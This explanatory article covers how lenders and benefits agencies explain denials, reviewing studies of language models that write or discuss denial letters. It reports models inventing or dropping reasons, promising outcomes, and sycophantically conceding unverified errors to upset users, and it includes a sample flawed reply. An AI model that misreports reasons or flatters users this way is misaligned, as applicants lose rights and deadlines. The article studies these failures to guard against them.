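The best reply to the concern that applicants will game a factor once they know about it is that the factor itself is weak, and secrecy only partly hides the weakness. Ustun and colleagues suggest a test for lenders. They can compare the easiest way to qualify through real improvements, such as higher income, with the easiest way when applicants can also change factors that are open to manipulation, such as their social media presence. If manipulation makes approval much easier, the lender should reconsider the factor.

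The other argument concerns trade secrets. One person's threshold reveals little about a complex model, but many people can pool their answers. If a lender approves people by adding up five weighted numbers, five exact points on the boundary between approval and refusal can be enough to reconstruct it. Volunteers in Germany have tried to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's credit score by collecting people's data. Ustun and colleagues reply that a lender can estimate how many answers someone would need to copy its model and design safeguards accordingly. The lender could also round its figures. Barocas and colleagues see a harder conflict with interactive tools, which are among the most promising forms of advice but reveal the most about a model. Some companies already accept that risk, including Credit Karma, which lets people simulate how certain changes would affect their credit score.

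Neither argument works well for public benefits, where the law sets the thresholds. Florida's corrected Medicaid letters, for example, link to the income limits.

In credit, the case for disclosure is strongest when one fixed cutoff decided the outcome. Telling an applicant that the lender rejects every credit score below 580 reveals almost nothing about the rest of its model and could save her from a pointless second application. When a complicated score decided the outcome, telling the applicant one or two conditions for approval, with the figures rounded, would give her most of the benefit at little risk to the lender.

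### What an assistant should tell the person

An assistant should get the conditions that would change a decision from the decision model and not make them up. Even when a language model made the decision, its account of what would change that decision is unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), researchers asked language models what would have changed their predictions. The changes the models suggested nearly always worked but were far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most suggestions didn't work. A loan applicant could hear that she needs $30,000 more income when $5,000 would do, or that $2,000 is enough when it isn't.

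If the lender's assistant can run the scorecard, it should give the whole condition, the date of the rules it used and the date on which the person might qualify. It shouldn't promise approval, because the rules or the person's finances may change. The man in the example could get this message:

> Paying down your cards would help but would not be enough by itself. Under our rules as of December 5, 2026, you scored 150 and needed 200. Paying your balances down to under 10% of your limits would bring you to 185. In June 2027, your late payment will count less against you, which would bring you to 205 if nothing else changed. We may change our rules before then, and we would look at your whole application again, so we can't promise to approve it.

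An independent assistant that has seen only the letter can't give the applicant these numbers. It can tell him that lower card balances usually help, that the letter doesn't show whether they would be enough, and that he can ask the lender before reapplying. If he has savings, it should also warn him not to use all of them to pay down his cards, because he may still be declined.

In benefits cases, a counterfactual often gives people a way to check the record rather than a goal to work toward. An agency's assistant might tell the man who lost 12 hours of home care that he would have kept them if the nurse had recorded that he needs help dressing. He can't make himself need more help, and the assistant must not suggest that he pretend to. But he does need help dressing, so the statement shows him which answer to dispute.

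Sometimes nothing the person can do soon would help. An assistant may be tempted to soften this with general tips on improving credit, but the person could spend months following them for nothing. It is kinder to be direct:

> Nothing you can do in the next year, including paying down your cards, would change this result under our current rules. We don't approve this loan within seven years of a bankruptcy, and our records show that yours was in March 2023. If the bankruptcy isn't yours or the date is wrong, you can tell us and we will check it.

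## How accurately language models explain a denial

A lender can compute the right reasons for a denial and still send a false explanation, because a language model may change the reasons when it puts them into words. In the earlier example, a lender denied a woman a car loan because her income was too low for the monthly payment. Suppose the lender had a second reason, that she had been in her job for only seven months. If she asks the lender's assistant why she was denied, it might give any of the replies in the table, which all sound helpful but differ from the lender's record.

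| Error | The lender's record | The assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cause | Income too low for the payment | "Your card balances eat up too much of your income." |
| Dropped reason | Income and time in job | "The only issue was your income." |
| Softened refusal | Refused on December 1 | "We can't move forward just yet." |
| Guessed deadline | Requests for review due by January 4 | "You have 60 days to ask for a review." |
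| Implied promise | No commitment about a new application | "Once you earn a bit more, you'll be all set." |
| Agreement under pressure | Income of $3,100 a month, from her pay stub | "You're right, we got your income wrong." |

In some of these errors, the model gives a true fact as the answer to the wrong question. Her card balances did lower her credit score, and she does have 60 days to get a free credit report.

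An assistant is most likely to concede a mistake that nobody has verified when the customer is upset. Language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model too agreeable. After such a concession, the customer may wait for a correction that isn't coming and miss the deadline for requesting a review.

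### Turning factors into prose

Most experiments on rewording start with SHAP values, which show how much each factor raised or lowered a model's prediction. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), an early one, used GPT-4o to turn SHAP values for house prices, student grades, mushrooms and computer files into short narratives, and then to grade them. With a plain instruction and no examples, every narrative got full marks for accuracy, but the prose was long and stiff. When the prompt included three handwritten examples of the desired style, the accuracy score fell to 78%.

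Part of that fall came from the grader, which marked down phrases such as "the larger file size" because it had no information about typical file sizes, and failed at least one correct description of a mushroom. Still, it had agreed with human graders on 96% of a test set, so accuracy is worth rechecking whenever someone adjusts an assistant's style.

Later studies took their measures from *How good is my story?* (2024), which test whether an explanation gives the correct value, direction (whether it helped or hurt) and order of importance for each factor. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens applied these measures to refusals in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026). Five language models each explained 100 credit denials, based on German loan records from the 1970s, and 300 unfavorable decisions about students, employees and law school applicants. Each model received the person's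 details and the three factors with the largest SHAP values. The table shows the percentage of statements about those factors that were correct in the credit cases.

| Model | Value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Mistral Large | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 |

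Even at 98% accuracy, 100 letters that each cover three factors would contain about six errors about whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant. A lender that sent 50,000 such letters a year could mislead up to 3,000 people. Newer models may do better, but institutions often choose small, cheap models for high-volume work, and those did worst.

When a model got the direction of a factor's effect wrong, 86% of the time it presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the German data, for instance, having no checking account counterintuitively lowered applicants' estimated risk, and GPT-4o-mini never described this correctly. An applicant who read its letter might open an account needlessly. When all three factors favored a student, two of the models made up a weakness, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

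These errors can affect some groups more than others even when the model writing the explanations has no information about group membership. GPT-4o-mini usually got the effect of one to five years' work experience backward, and more women than men in the employee data had that much experience. As a result, it gave the right direction for the most important factor to 37% of women and 70% of men. The two most accurate models showed no such gaps.

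When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of law school applicants, 38% of its letters to non-white applicants and 12% of its letters to white applicants said that race or gender had played no part in the decision. This disclaimer left less room to explain other factors. A lender can avoid most of this problem by not giving protected characteristics to the model that writes its letters.

Language models can misstate the reasons for a denial even when given correct information and careful instructions. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model put the chance of default at 94%. The researchers gave a small language model the main factors, marked as raising or lowering the risk, and told it to describe their effects. The resulting explanation attributed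 the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered it. It left out the size of the loan, which had raised the risk almost three times as much as any other factor. One case with a weak model can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a model can override correct information with its own assumptions about who is a bad borrower.

### When a true reason isn't enough

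An assistant can also mislead someone without stating anything false. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing with assets over the limit and a home it could live in. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. A language model, given the rules and the application, gave only the assets as the reason for the denial. If the family spends down its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

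The study tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, including simplified versions of those for SNAP, public housing and federal student aid. It counted an explanation as usable if some change to the facts named in the explanation could reverse the decision. In a set of cases where most had more than one independent reason for denial, five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave usable explanations 92% to 99% of the time. The smallest open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. When a case had four or more reasons for denial, the average for the Anthropic and OpenAI models fell to 84%.

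The cases were synthetic, and the study counted every combination of facts equally, so these figures don't show how often real applicants get incomplete explanations. The measure is also lenient, because it doesn't assess the quality of the model's specific advice. When 13 of the models addressed the applicant directly, following their advice exactly would have led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

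All 14 open models with room to improve did better when Arunkumar asked them for every rule that caused the denial. An agency that already has the full list of reasons should give the model that list rather than have it infer the reasons.

An independent assistant usually has neither the list nor the rules. Gemma 4 31B, one of the best open models, gave usable explanations in 97% of cases when it had the rules and 58% when it didn't. For public housing, the rate fell from 100% to 15% without the rules. Someone who asks a chatbot about a benefits denial should therefore give it both the denial letter and any regulation the letter cites.

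Language models can still get the law wrong when they search it. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested commercial research tools for lawyers on unemployment law, including whether a state may deduct SNAP overpayments from unemployment benefits. Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes for Alaska, citing provisions on SNAP debts and child support that don't allow it. Lexis+ AI found only six of the ten states on the government's list. That list, which served as the answer key, was also incomplete.

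A randomized trial described in *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on SNAP call centers, found that accurate chatbots can help caseworkers answer factual questions.

A test needs cases where the right answer is no to catch an assistant that tells people what they want to hear. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) has a suitable design. For each of 50 government benefits, it includes one question from a person who qualifies and one from a person who doesn't. An agency could add a follow-up in which the person insists that the answer is wrong, and count how often the assistant changes its answer.

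### How agencies use AI to rewrite notices

State unemployment agencies have used language models more cautiously, mainly to rewrite standard messages that staff then check. In New Jersey, several systems sent claimants notices inconsistently, some on paper and some by email. The state began redesigning the notices in March 2022, according to its *New Jersey Unemployment Insurance Emails Case Study* (2023). The governor's office announced in *Governor Murphy Unveils AI Tool For State Employees and Training Course* (2024) that the state had later used AI to help put emails into plain language, and that residents responded 35% faster.

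That result is encouraging for emails that ask people to do something. It doesn't show whether the AI preserved the meaning, or whether it would in a denial letter, where a small change in wording can alter someone's rights.

Indiana's unemployment agency has 750 documents, many full of legal terms, and estimated that rewriting them by hand would take 13 years. It expected to finish in two years by using a chatbot and having people check its output, according to the Indiana Department of Workforce Development's *DWD Enhances Unemployment Insurance Communication with AI-Powered Plain Language Tool*. The agency gave no figures on how many errors the checks caught.

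Translation can also change an explanation's meaning. New Jersey built a glossary of unemployment terms in plain English and Spanish, and checked the translations with bilingual call center staff and against output from Google and ChatGPT, StateScoop reported. Illinois then added the Spanish glossary to the machine translation tool for its own unemployment website, according to U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit that worked on the project. With a glossary, a model can use fixed translations for terms with legal meaning and translate the rest of a sentence freely.

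In these projects, a person can approve each text once before thousands of people receive it. A model that writes a new letter for every applicant removes that safeguard, so the institution has to check each letter some other way.

### Checking each message against the record

A safer system treats the reasons as data and lets the language model write only the text around them. It could work as follows:

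1. When the institution makes the decision, it saves the outcome, every principal reason, the figures behind the reasons and all deadlines. Staff have already approved a sentence for each possible reason.
2. Software inserts those sentences and dates. The model writes the greeting, the transitions and the answers to follow-up questions, but can't edit the inserted text.
3. Before the message goes out, a checker breaks it into separate claims and compares each one with the record. If a claim has no source, the model tries again. If it fails repeatedly, the person gets a standard template.
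4. Employees read a random sample of the messages that passed, as well as any that prompted a complaint.
5. The institution stores the message or conversation together with the record and the version of the model that wrote it.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that the checker test whether each factor in the text was in the data, whether the direction of its effect is right, and whether the most important factor appears. For a denial letter, the last test must be stricter and require every principal reason to appear. The checker should also confirm that dates and amounts match exactly, and flag promises and any hint that the decision is still open.

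There is good evidence that checking a model's explanations reduces errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a language model listed the claims in each of 100 narratives, and an ordinary program compared them with the SHAP values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote the faulty narratives. The number with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after another. This was the worst of four batches, so a typical batch had less room to improve. In versions of the system that also asked for smoother prose, the order of the factors became less accurate on four of the five datasets. An institution should therefore check accuracy after any polishing.

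When a language model checks explanations for errors, how many it catches depends heavily on which model is used. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) found errors in 22% to 41% of the explanations that three open models wrote, none of which were about credit. The best writer produced 209 faulty explanations out of 940. One checking model caught most of these, though the paper reports the number as both 164 and 182. Another missed 200 of the 209.

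How well a language model checks an explanation also depends on the question it is asked. When Arunkumar asked models whether an explanation's reasons were correct, they gave high ratings to 84% to 89% of explanations, including many that would have led to a second denial. GPT-6 Luna was very good at telling usable explanations from useless ones when asked instead whether changing the named facts would get the request approved.

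Employees who check a random sample of denial letters can miss rare errors. If they read 300 letters and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all letters are wrong. At an institution that sends 100,000 letters a year, that could still mean almost 1,000 wrong ones. Sampling can reveal common faults, but it can't show that a particular person's letter is correct.

The checker also can't detect a mistake in the record, such as a nurse's wrong answer in a home care assessment. Checking whether the stated reason justifies the decision under the law is a separate task. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system for checking this in California's food assistance notices, using the state's eligibility manual and published appeal decisions.

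### Whether to use a template instead

A good template is usually better than generated text for the formal notice. It can include the person's own figures and dates with no risk of an invented cause. It also takes less work to check, because staff review the wording once. Templates have also failed badly, as in GMAC's letter to Terry Fischl and Florida's Medicaid terminations, but those institutions could have fixed their templates without generating new prose for each person.

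The main argument for letters written by language models is that they are easier to read, and the evidence for this is weak. Mermigkis and colleagues found that language models lowered the reading level of technical explanations from postgraduate to roughly first-year college, which is still too hard for many people who get denial letters. They also compared the models' explanations with raw technical output, which no lender would send to an applicant.

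A language model is more useful after the notice arrives, because it can answer questions a template can't, such as whether overtime counted, and can explain the same sentence in different ways. The institution could use a model to help draft the template, have staff approve it, and offer an assistant that can discuss the letter but can't change its reasons. The notice should still be complete by itself, since explanations by telephone did not make up for the defects in the letters in Fischl's case or Florida's.

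### What each assistant owes the person

The institution's assistant should make clear that it is software and that it didn't make the decision. A phrase like "I've reviewed your file and I can't approve this" suggests that someone has just reconsidered the case. The person who was denied may then think they have used up their chance for a human review.

If an assistant has been instructed to keep something confidential, such as an income cutoff, it should tell the person that it isn't allowed to share it. If it claims not to know or changes the subject, the person won't know to ask elsewhere. A lender can't use confidentiality to hide a principal reason for a denial.

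AI developers' rules support some of these duties. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets businesses restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, "even if not why", so they can look for help elsewhere. Claude also must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, lets an assistant withhold a business's confidential instructions but not lie about them.

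Businesses that use OpenAI's models must follow its usage policies, which, as revised in October 2025, forbid the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". Those areas include credit, insurance and essential government services. A chatbot that only explains a decision doesn't break this rule.

Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, goes further. A business that uses Claude to advise consumers on matters such as loans or insurance must disclose that it uses AI and have a qualified professional review the content first. Read literally, the review requirement rules out live chat, because nobody reads each reply before the customer does. A lender would come closest to complying by limiting the assistant to reasons and instructions that its staff approved in advance. The developers enforce these policies against their business customers, so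 a person who gets a bad explanation can't rely on the policies in court. Both companies also revise their policies often, so an institution needs to check the current version.

An independent assistant should separate what it has read from what it infers. If a denial letter gives "insufficient income", the assistant can report that as the lender's stated reason. If it suspects that the lender ignored the applicant's overtime, it should call this a guess and tell her how to find out. If she insists that the lender is wrong, it can help her make the strongest honest case for a review, but it shouldn't tell her that she will win.

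### Who pays for a chatbot's mistake

A Canadian case shows how an institution can become liable for what its chatbot tells people. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount after traveling, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow that. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

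In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, holding that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also found that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

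The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, including American ones. A person who missed an appeal deadline because of a chatbot might also find it harder than Moffatt did to prove a loss, since they would have to show that the appeal could have succeeded. But the reasoning fits lenders and insurers well, and a correct denial letter may not protect an institution if its chatbot contradicts the letter. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation. Many people won't, so the institution should store the transcript and give the person a copy.

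### A bad reply and a better one

Suppose the woman who was turned down for the car loan writes to the lender's assistant that she earns plenty, that the decision is wrong and that she wants it fixed. A poorly designed assistant might answer:

> I'm so sorry about this! I looked at your file again, and I agree that your income should be enough. We can't move forward yet because your card balances are straining your budget. Once you pay them down, you'll be all set. You have 60 days to ask for a review.

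This reply contains all six errors from the table, and it also implies that the assistant has reviewed her case. She might spend her savings on her cards and ask for a review three weeks too late. An assistant that kept to the record could answer:

> I'm an automated assistant. I didn't make this decision and I can't change it. On December 1, we refused your application for two reasons: your income was too low for the monthly payment, and you had been in your job for only seven months. Your card balances were not a reason.
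>
> We recorded your income as $3,100 a month, based on your pay stub. If that is wrong or leaves something out, such as overtime, you can send us proof and ask for an employee to review the decision. We need to receive your request by January 4, 2027. I can't tell you whether a review would change the result, and I'm not allowed to share the income we require.

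## How people respond to the way a denial is delivered

Two denial letters that give the same accurate reasons can get different reactions, depending on where in the letter the refusal appears, how warm the tone is and whether a person or a machine delivers it. Institutions usually want people to be less angry, while applicants need to understand the decision and contest it if it is wrong. Most experiments measure perceived fairness or satisfaction, so their results are more useful to institutions than to applicants.

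### Whether an explanation helps

People who are denied credit, benefits or an insurance claim can still think the process was fair. Psychologists call the fairness of a process procedural justice, and study it separately from the fairness of the outcome. People who know how an agency reached its decision can judge the process, and those who think the process was fair are more likely to accept the result.

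*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) combined the results of 54 independent samples. Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Explanations helped more after unfavorable outcomes, which supports giving reasons in a denial. But much of this field grew out of research on fairness at work, which Bobocel and Zdaniuk trace to the early 1980s, and a worker passed over for a bonus may not react like someone losing home care.

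Shaw, Wild and Colquitt also found that excuses, which deny full responsibility for the outcome, worked better than justifications, which accept responsibility and defend the decision. *Explanations* found a similar advantage for excuses and apologies among customers let down by a service, but only when the customers thought the explanation was a good one.

The wording that calms people most may be misleading, in which case an honest institution shouldn't use it. A Medicaid agency can truthfully write that the law sets the income limit and its staff can't change it. A lender that writes "the system declined your application" is also making an excuse, but a misleading one, because the lender chose the system and set the pass mark.

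Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested explanations of automated decisions in the UK. They interviewed 19 people and ran two online experiments, using fictional people whom a computer had refused a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, or whose bank accounts it had frozen. The team compared four styles of explanation:

- how much each factor counted for or against the person
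- what would have had to be different, which is a counterfactual explanation
- a similar past customer and what happened to them
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation.

In the larger experiment, 325 people each read 12 cases, and those who got explanations saw only one style. The style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In the smaller experiment, 65 people saw several lenders or insurers refuse the same person, each with a different style of explanation, and the style made a clear difference. The similar-customer style did worst, especially compared with counterfactuals. One insurer denied a driver named Sarah its cheapest price and told her only that Claire, who drove much as she did, had later had an accident. Interviewees objected to judging one person by another's record. They were more positive about a lender that told an applicant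 how much more income he needed.

Most people who are denied see only one explanation, so its style may affect their sense of fairness less than it affects what they can do next. Their feeling that a decision was fair is also no evidence that the explanation was true. Binns and colleagues didn't test whether explanations were faithful, and they warned that a style could make decisions seem fairer by exploiting people's biases.

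### Whether to put the refusal first

Business-writing textbooks long advised opening a refusal with a "buffer", a neutral or pleasant sentence that delays the bad news. Kitty Locker, an English professor, tested that advice in two experiments described in Ohio State University's *Up-Front Rejection The Best Policy For Most Refusal Letters* (1999). She gave 886 college students a letter from a furniture store refusing them credit, and 663 others a letter rejecting them from graduate school. Some letters opened with a buffer and others with the refusal. Half the credit letters ended by encouraging the student to buy the store's furniture anyway.

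Locker concluded that writers should leave out the buffer (the neutral or pleasant opening before a refusal) and don't need a positive ending, because both may annoy readers, who can usually see through them. A brief reason made students more likely to think the decision was fair, but they were imagining the refusals, and someone who needs the money might react differently. Putting the refusal first can also prevent confusion, because an assistant that opens with thanks and encouragement may leave a person unsure whether the lender has refused them.

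Surprise made a large difference. Students who hadn't expected the store to refuse them reacted more strongly and were less willing to shop there again. In the graduate school experiment, Locker told half the students that three other schools had admitted them and told the rest that five of their six schools had rejected them. The results supported the idea that rejection hurts most when people have few other options.

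A lender can reduce surprise by publishing its fixed cutoffs before people apply. It should be careful about sharing them through a chatbot, because the conversation may itself count as a denial.

Locker also advised giving a reason when it makes the organization look good, but a lender has to state the principal reasons even when they are embarrassing.

### Whether it matters that a machine brings the news

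Two groups of marketing researchers found that customers largely do not resent a refusal for coming from a computer, although managers often worry that they will. The groups disagree about whether bad news is easier to take from a machine.

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) found in *Bad News?* that when an offer was worse than expected, such as an Uber ride home at triple the earlier price, people were more satisfied and more likely to buy if an AI agent made it rather than a human. When the offer was better than expected, they responded better to a human. The researchers' explanation is that people don't think a machine has motives, so they don't see its bad offers as greedy or its good offers as kind.

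Yalcin, Lim, van Osselaer and Puntoni ran ten experiments on acceptances and rejections, including some on loan applications. They told participants at random that either an algorithm or an employee had made the decision, then asked what they thought of the company. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2022), participants were less pleased by an acceptance from an algorithm than by one from an employee, but the difference was smaller for rejections. Puntoni said in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?* that people protect their self-esteem by blaming the decision-maker for bad news, whether it is a person or an algorithm.

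The difference between offers and rejections probably explains much of the disagreement. A buyer who sees a high price wonders whether the seller is being greedy, but that suspicion seems to go away when a machine makes the offer. A rejected applicant has no offer to consider, only a judgment about themselves. Garvey and colleagues listed rejections among the bad news that companies should deliver by AI, but Yalcin's experiments are closer to a credit denial and give little support for that advice. A higher insurance premium or a smaller loan is an offer, so Garvey's result may apply there.

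The studies also covered different stages of a decision. Xu and Qi, in *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, found that customers generally preferred human loan officers, whom they saw as more humane and trustworthy, and that they accepted algorithms more readily when they could understand the process. People can prefer a human beforehand and still be equally unhappy with a refusal from either. Some of the people Binns and colleagues interviewed found automated decisions dehumanizing, and one complained that "there's no sense of negotiation". They were reacting to the use of a computer at all and had no matching human decision for comparison.

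Few of the people in these studies had anything to lose. Researchers at University College Dublin did use real money, in a game where participants could accept an offer of 10 cents or walk away. TechRound reported that people took poor deals from what they thought was an AI more often than the researchers had expected. That agrees with Garvey's result, but 10 cents is far less than what an applicant for a car loan has at stake.

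In an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team and a UK government data ethics center, participants decided how much money to give two "bankers", one of whom used an algorithm to approve loans. They moved twice as much money away from that banker when the algorithm used information, such as a postcode, that could reveal a person's sex or ethnicity. The participants were judging other people's banks, but their choices suggest that people care about what information an algorithm uses as well as whether one is used.

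In most of these experiments, the machine made the decision or the offer, but a chatbot may instead deliver a loan officer's decision, or an employee may read out a model's score. The message should therefore make clear who decided and who is only passing on the news. Yalcin and her colleagues found that when a company didn't say who had decided, customers assumed a human had.

### When calm hides a justified appeal

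If people accept worse treatment from a machine, an institution could use one to reduce complaints without improving any decisions. Garvey said in University of Kentucky's *AI Bot vs Live Agent* that the research began with the question of whether people have a blind spot that leads them to accept offers from an AI that they would refuse from a human. He and his co-authors raise this ethical problem but also advise managers to use AI to deliver bad news.

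The risk extends to people who were wrongly denied. Binns and colleagues interviewed one person who found it hard to call a computer's decision unfair, because a computer just does what it is told. Someone who thinks that way may overlook the people who chose the data and the cutoff, and think there is nobody to appeal to.

An institution can't detect this harm by counting complaints. Suppose an agency denies 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and tries out a calmer letter. In this invented example, the results might be:

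| | Old letter | Calmer letter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly denied people who appeal | 60 | 40 |
| Correctly denied people who appeal | 200 | 60 |
| Total appeals | 260 | 100 |

Twenty more people would have lost benefits they were entitled to, but the agency might call the letter a success because appeals would have fallen by more than half. To detect this harm, the agency could randomly choose which of the two letters each person gets and have staff recheck a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. It could then compare how often the wrongly denied people in each group had appealed.

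Making denial letters upsetting would be a mistake, because someone who is furious or ashamed may throw the letter away. A clear, specific reason can calm people by letting them check the decision. It can spare a correctly denied person a pointless hearing, and it helps those with a good case find the error. But a friendly tone, or a machine that seems to have no motives, can calm everyone equally, including the people who should appeal.

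### Whether warmth costs accuracy

Institutions often want an assistant to sound warm, especially with upset customers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how training a model to be warm affects its answers. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, first came out in 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping the content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the result and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. They then added feelings or mistaken beliefs to the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

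| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Denied applicants often write messages that express both distress and a mistaken belief. A man might tell the assistant that he is desperate and that he is sure he has 60 days to appeal, when he has 30. The experiment suggests that a warm assistant is more likely to agree with him, although it didn't include denials.

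To check whether training in general had caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that training models to be warm makes them less reliable, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. Training on the original replies often lowered performance as much. One model's general knowledge score fell by 14 points with the original replies and by 5 points with the warm ones. The researchers attribute the declines to the mismatch between casual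 conversations and the test questions.

Their criticism is partly right, because training on poorly matched data can clearly harm a model whatever its tone. But it is hard to explain the cold models in the earlier study that way. Shi and colleagues ran a second experiment with 4,803 examples that matched the tests better, and training for constant warmth still lowered scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Models trained to match their tone to the topic did better in all three cases.

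Most lenders will write instructions for an existing model, so tests of instructions are more relevant to them. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time, its general-knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%. It avoided that loss when they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. None of the instructions eliminated its tendency to agree with users, so a lender still has to check its replies against the record.

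An assistant can also fail an upset person by saying too little. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 Reddit posts in which people described conflicts and asked whether they were in the wrong. Each model first judged the post as a stranger's story, then replied to it as the user's own message. Depending on the model, 28% to 46% of the critical judgments were missing from the second reply. In one example, a juror hid that he knew the defendant from college. A model judged this highly unethical when the juror was a stranger but was much gentler when he was the user.

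Most of the models held back more when told about the user's mood, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects. The models often avoided giving a view rather than openly taking the user's side. The study measures inconsistency rather than error because Reddit disputes have no agreed correct answers. Shi and colleagues found that emotional messages slightly reduced agreement with users, but they used multiple-choice questions, which leave less room for evasion.

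An evasive answer could harm someone deciding whether to appeal. For example, a woman who has told an independent assistant that she is lonely and short of money may ask if her evidence is good enough. If it isn't, she needs to hear that while she still has time to get more evidence.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that more agreeable personas made 9 of 13 models more likely to flatter or agree with users. But most models agreed less when given a persona than when given none, so a lender doesn't have to avoid personas and could choose one that is courteous and frank.

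### Whether plain wording changes what people do

Rewording a letter can change behavior, but the clearest evidence comes from letters that offer people money. For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax agency to send different letters to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit despite an earlier notice. More people claimed when the letter was simpler or prominently stated how much they could get. Wording meant to reduce stigma made no difference.

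That was a randomized experiment, so the letters caused the change. New Jersey's report of faster responses to its plain-language unemployment emails is weaker evidence, because other things may have changed at the same time.

A denial letter is harder to act on than an offer of money, because the reader has to decide whether the institution is wrong instead of just claiming the money. Simpler wording probably makes the deadline and instructions easier to follow, but it could make mistakes harder to spot if the writer cuts the figures needed to find them. An agency testing a new letter should therefore count how many people respond, and also ask readers to explain the reason for the denial in their own words and to find a planted error.

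### A reply to an upset person

Suppose the man whose home care is dropping from 40 hours a week to 28 writes to the agency's assistant, "I can't even get dressed by myself. How can you people do this?" The assistant could answer:

> I'm an automated assistant. I didn't make this decision and I can't change it. Your home care is due to drop from 40 hours a week to 28 on December 18 because your last assessment recorded that you can dress without help. You've told me that you can't. I'm sorry. I know the cut could leave you without help on some evenings. You can ask for a hearing, and if you ask before December 18, your 40 hours should continue until there is a decision. Would you like me to send the hearing request now? You can also ask me anything about the decision, or ask to speak to a person.

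The reply always gives the decision first, followed by the reason, the deadline, one next step, and room for questions. Experiments support part of this order, and the rest is based on judgment.

| Part of the reply | Basis |
|---|---|
| Decision first | Tested by Locker, on students reading letters |
| Specific reason | Tested in many settings, mainly for its effect on perceived fairness |
| Deadline before anything optional | Judgment, because missing it can end the person's rights |
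| One next step | Judgment, though the people Binns and colleagues interviewed valued reasons they could act on |
| Questions last | Judgment |
| Brief sympathy | Judgment, informed by the experiments on warmth |

The assistant states the decision before expressing sympathy, so the sympathy doesn't act as a buffer. The assistant acknowledges a real consequence without conceding that the agency made a mistake. It also repeats the man's account without ruling on it, which shows him the point to dispute.

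If he replies with more anger, the assistant should answer what he asked and, if he hasn't yet decided about the hearing, remind him of the date. It shouldn't repeat the whole message or add more apologies. Over the phone, a voice agent should pause after each part of the message, because he can't scroll back to find the deadline. It should also offer to send the details in writing.

### When to bring in a person

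No experiment described here tested when an assistant should hand over to an employee, so these rules are also judgment. It should do so when:

- the person asks for a human
- the assistant can't find the record, or the record conflicts with the letter
- the person disputes a fact and the deadline is close
- the person still doesn't understand after a second explanation
- the decision threatens someone's medicine, food, housing or personal care
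- the person may be in danger.

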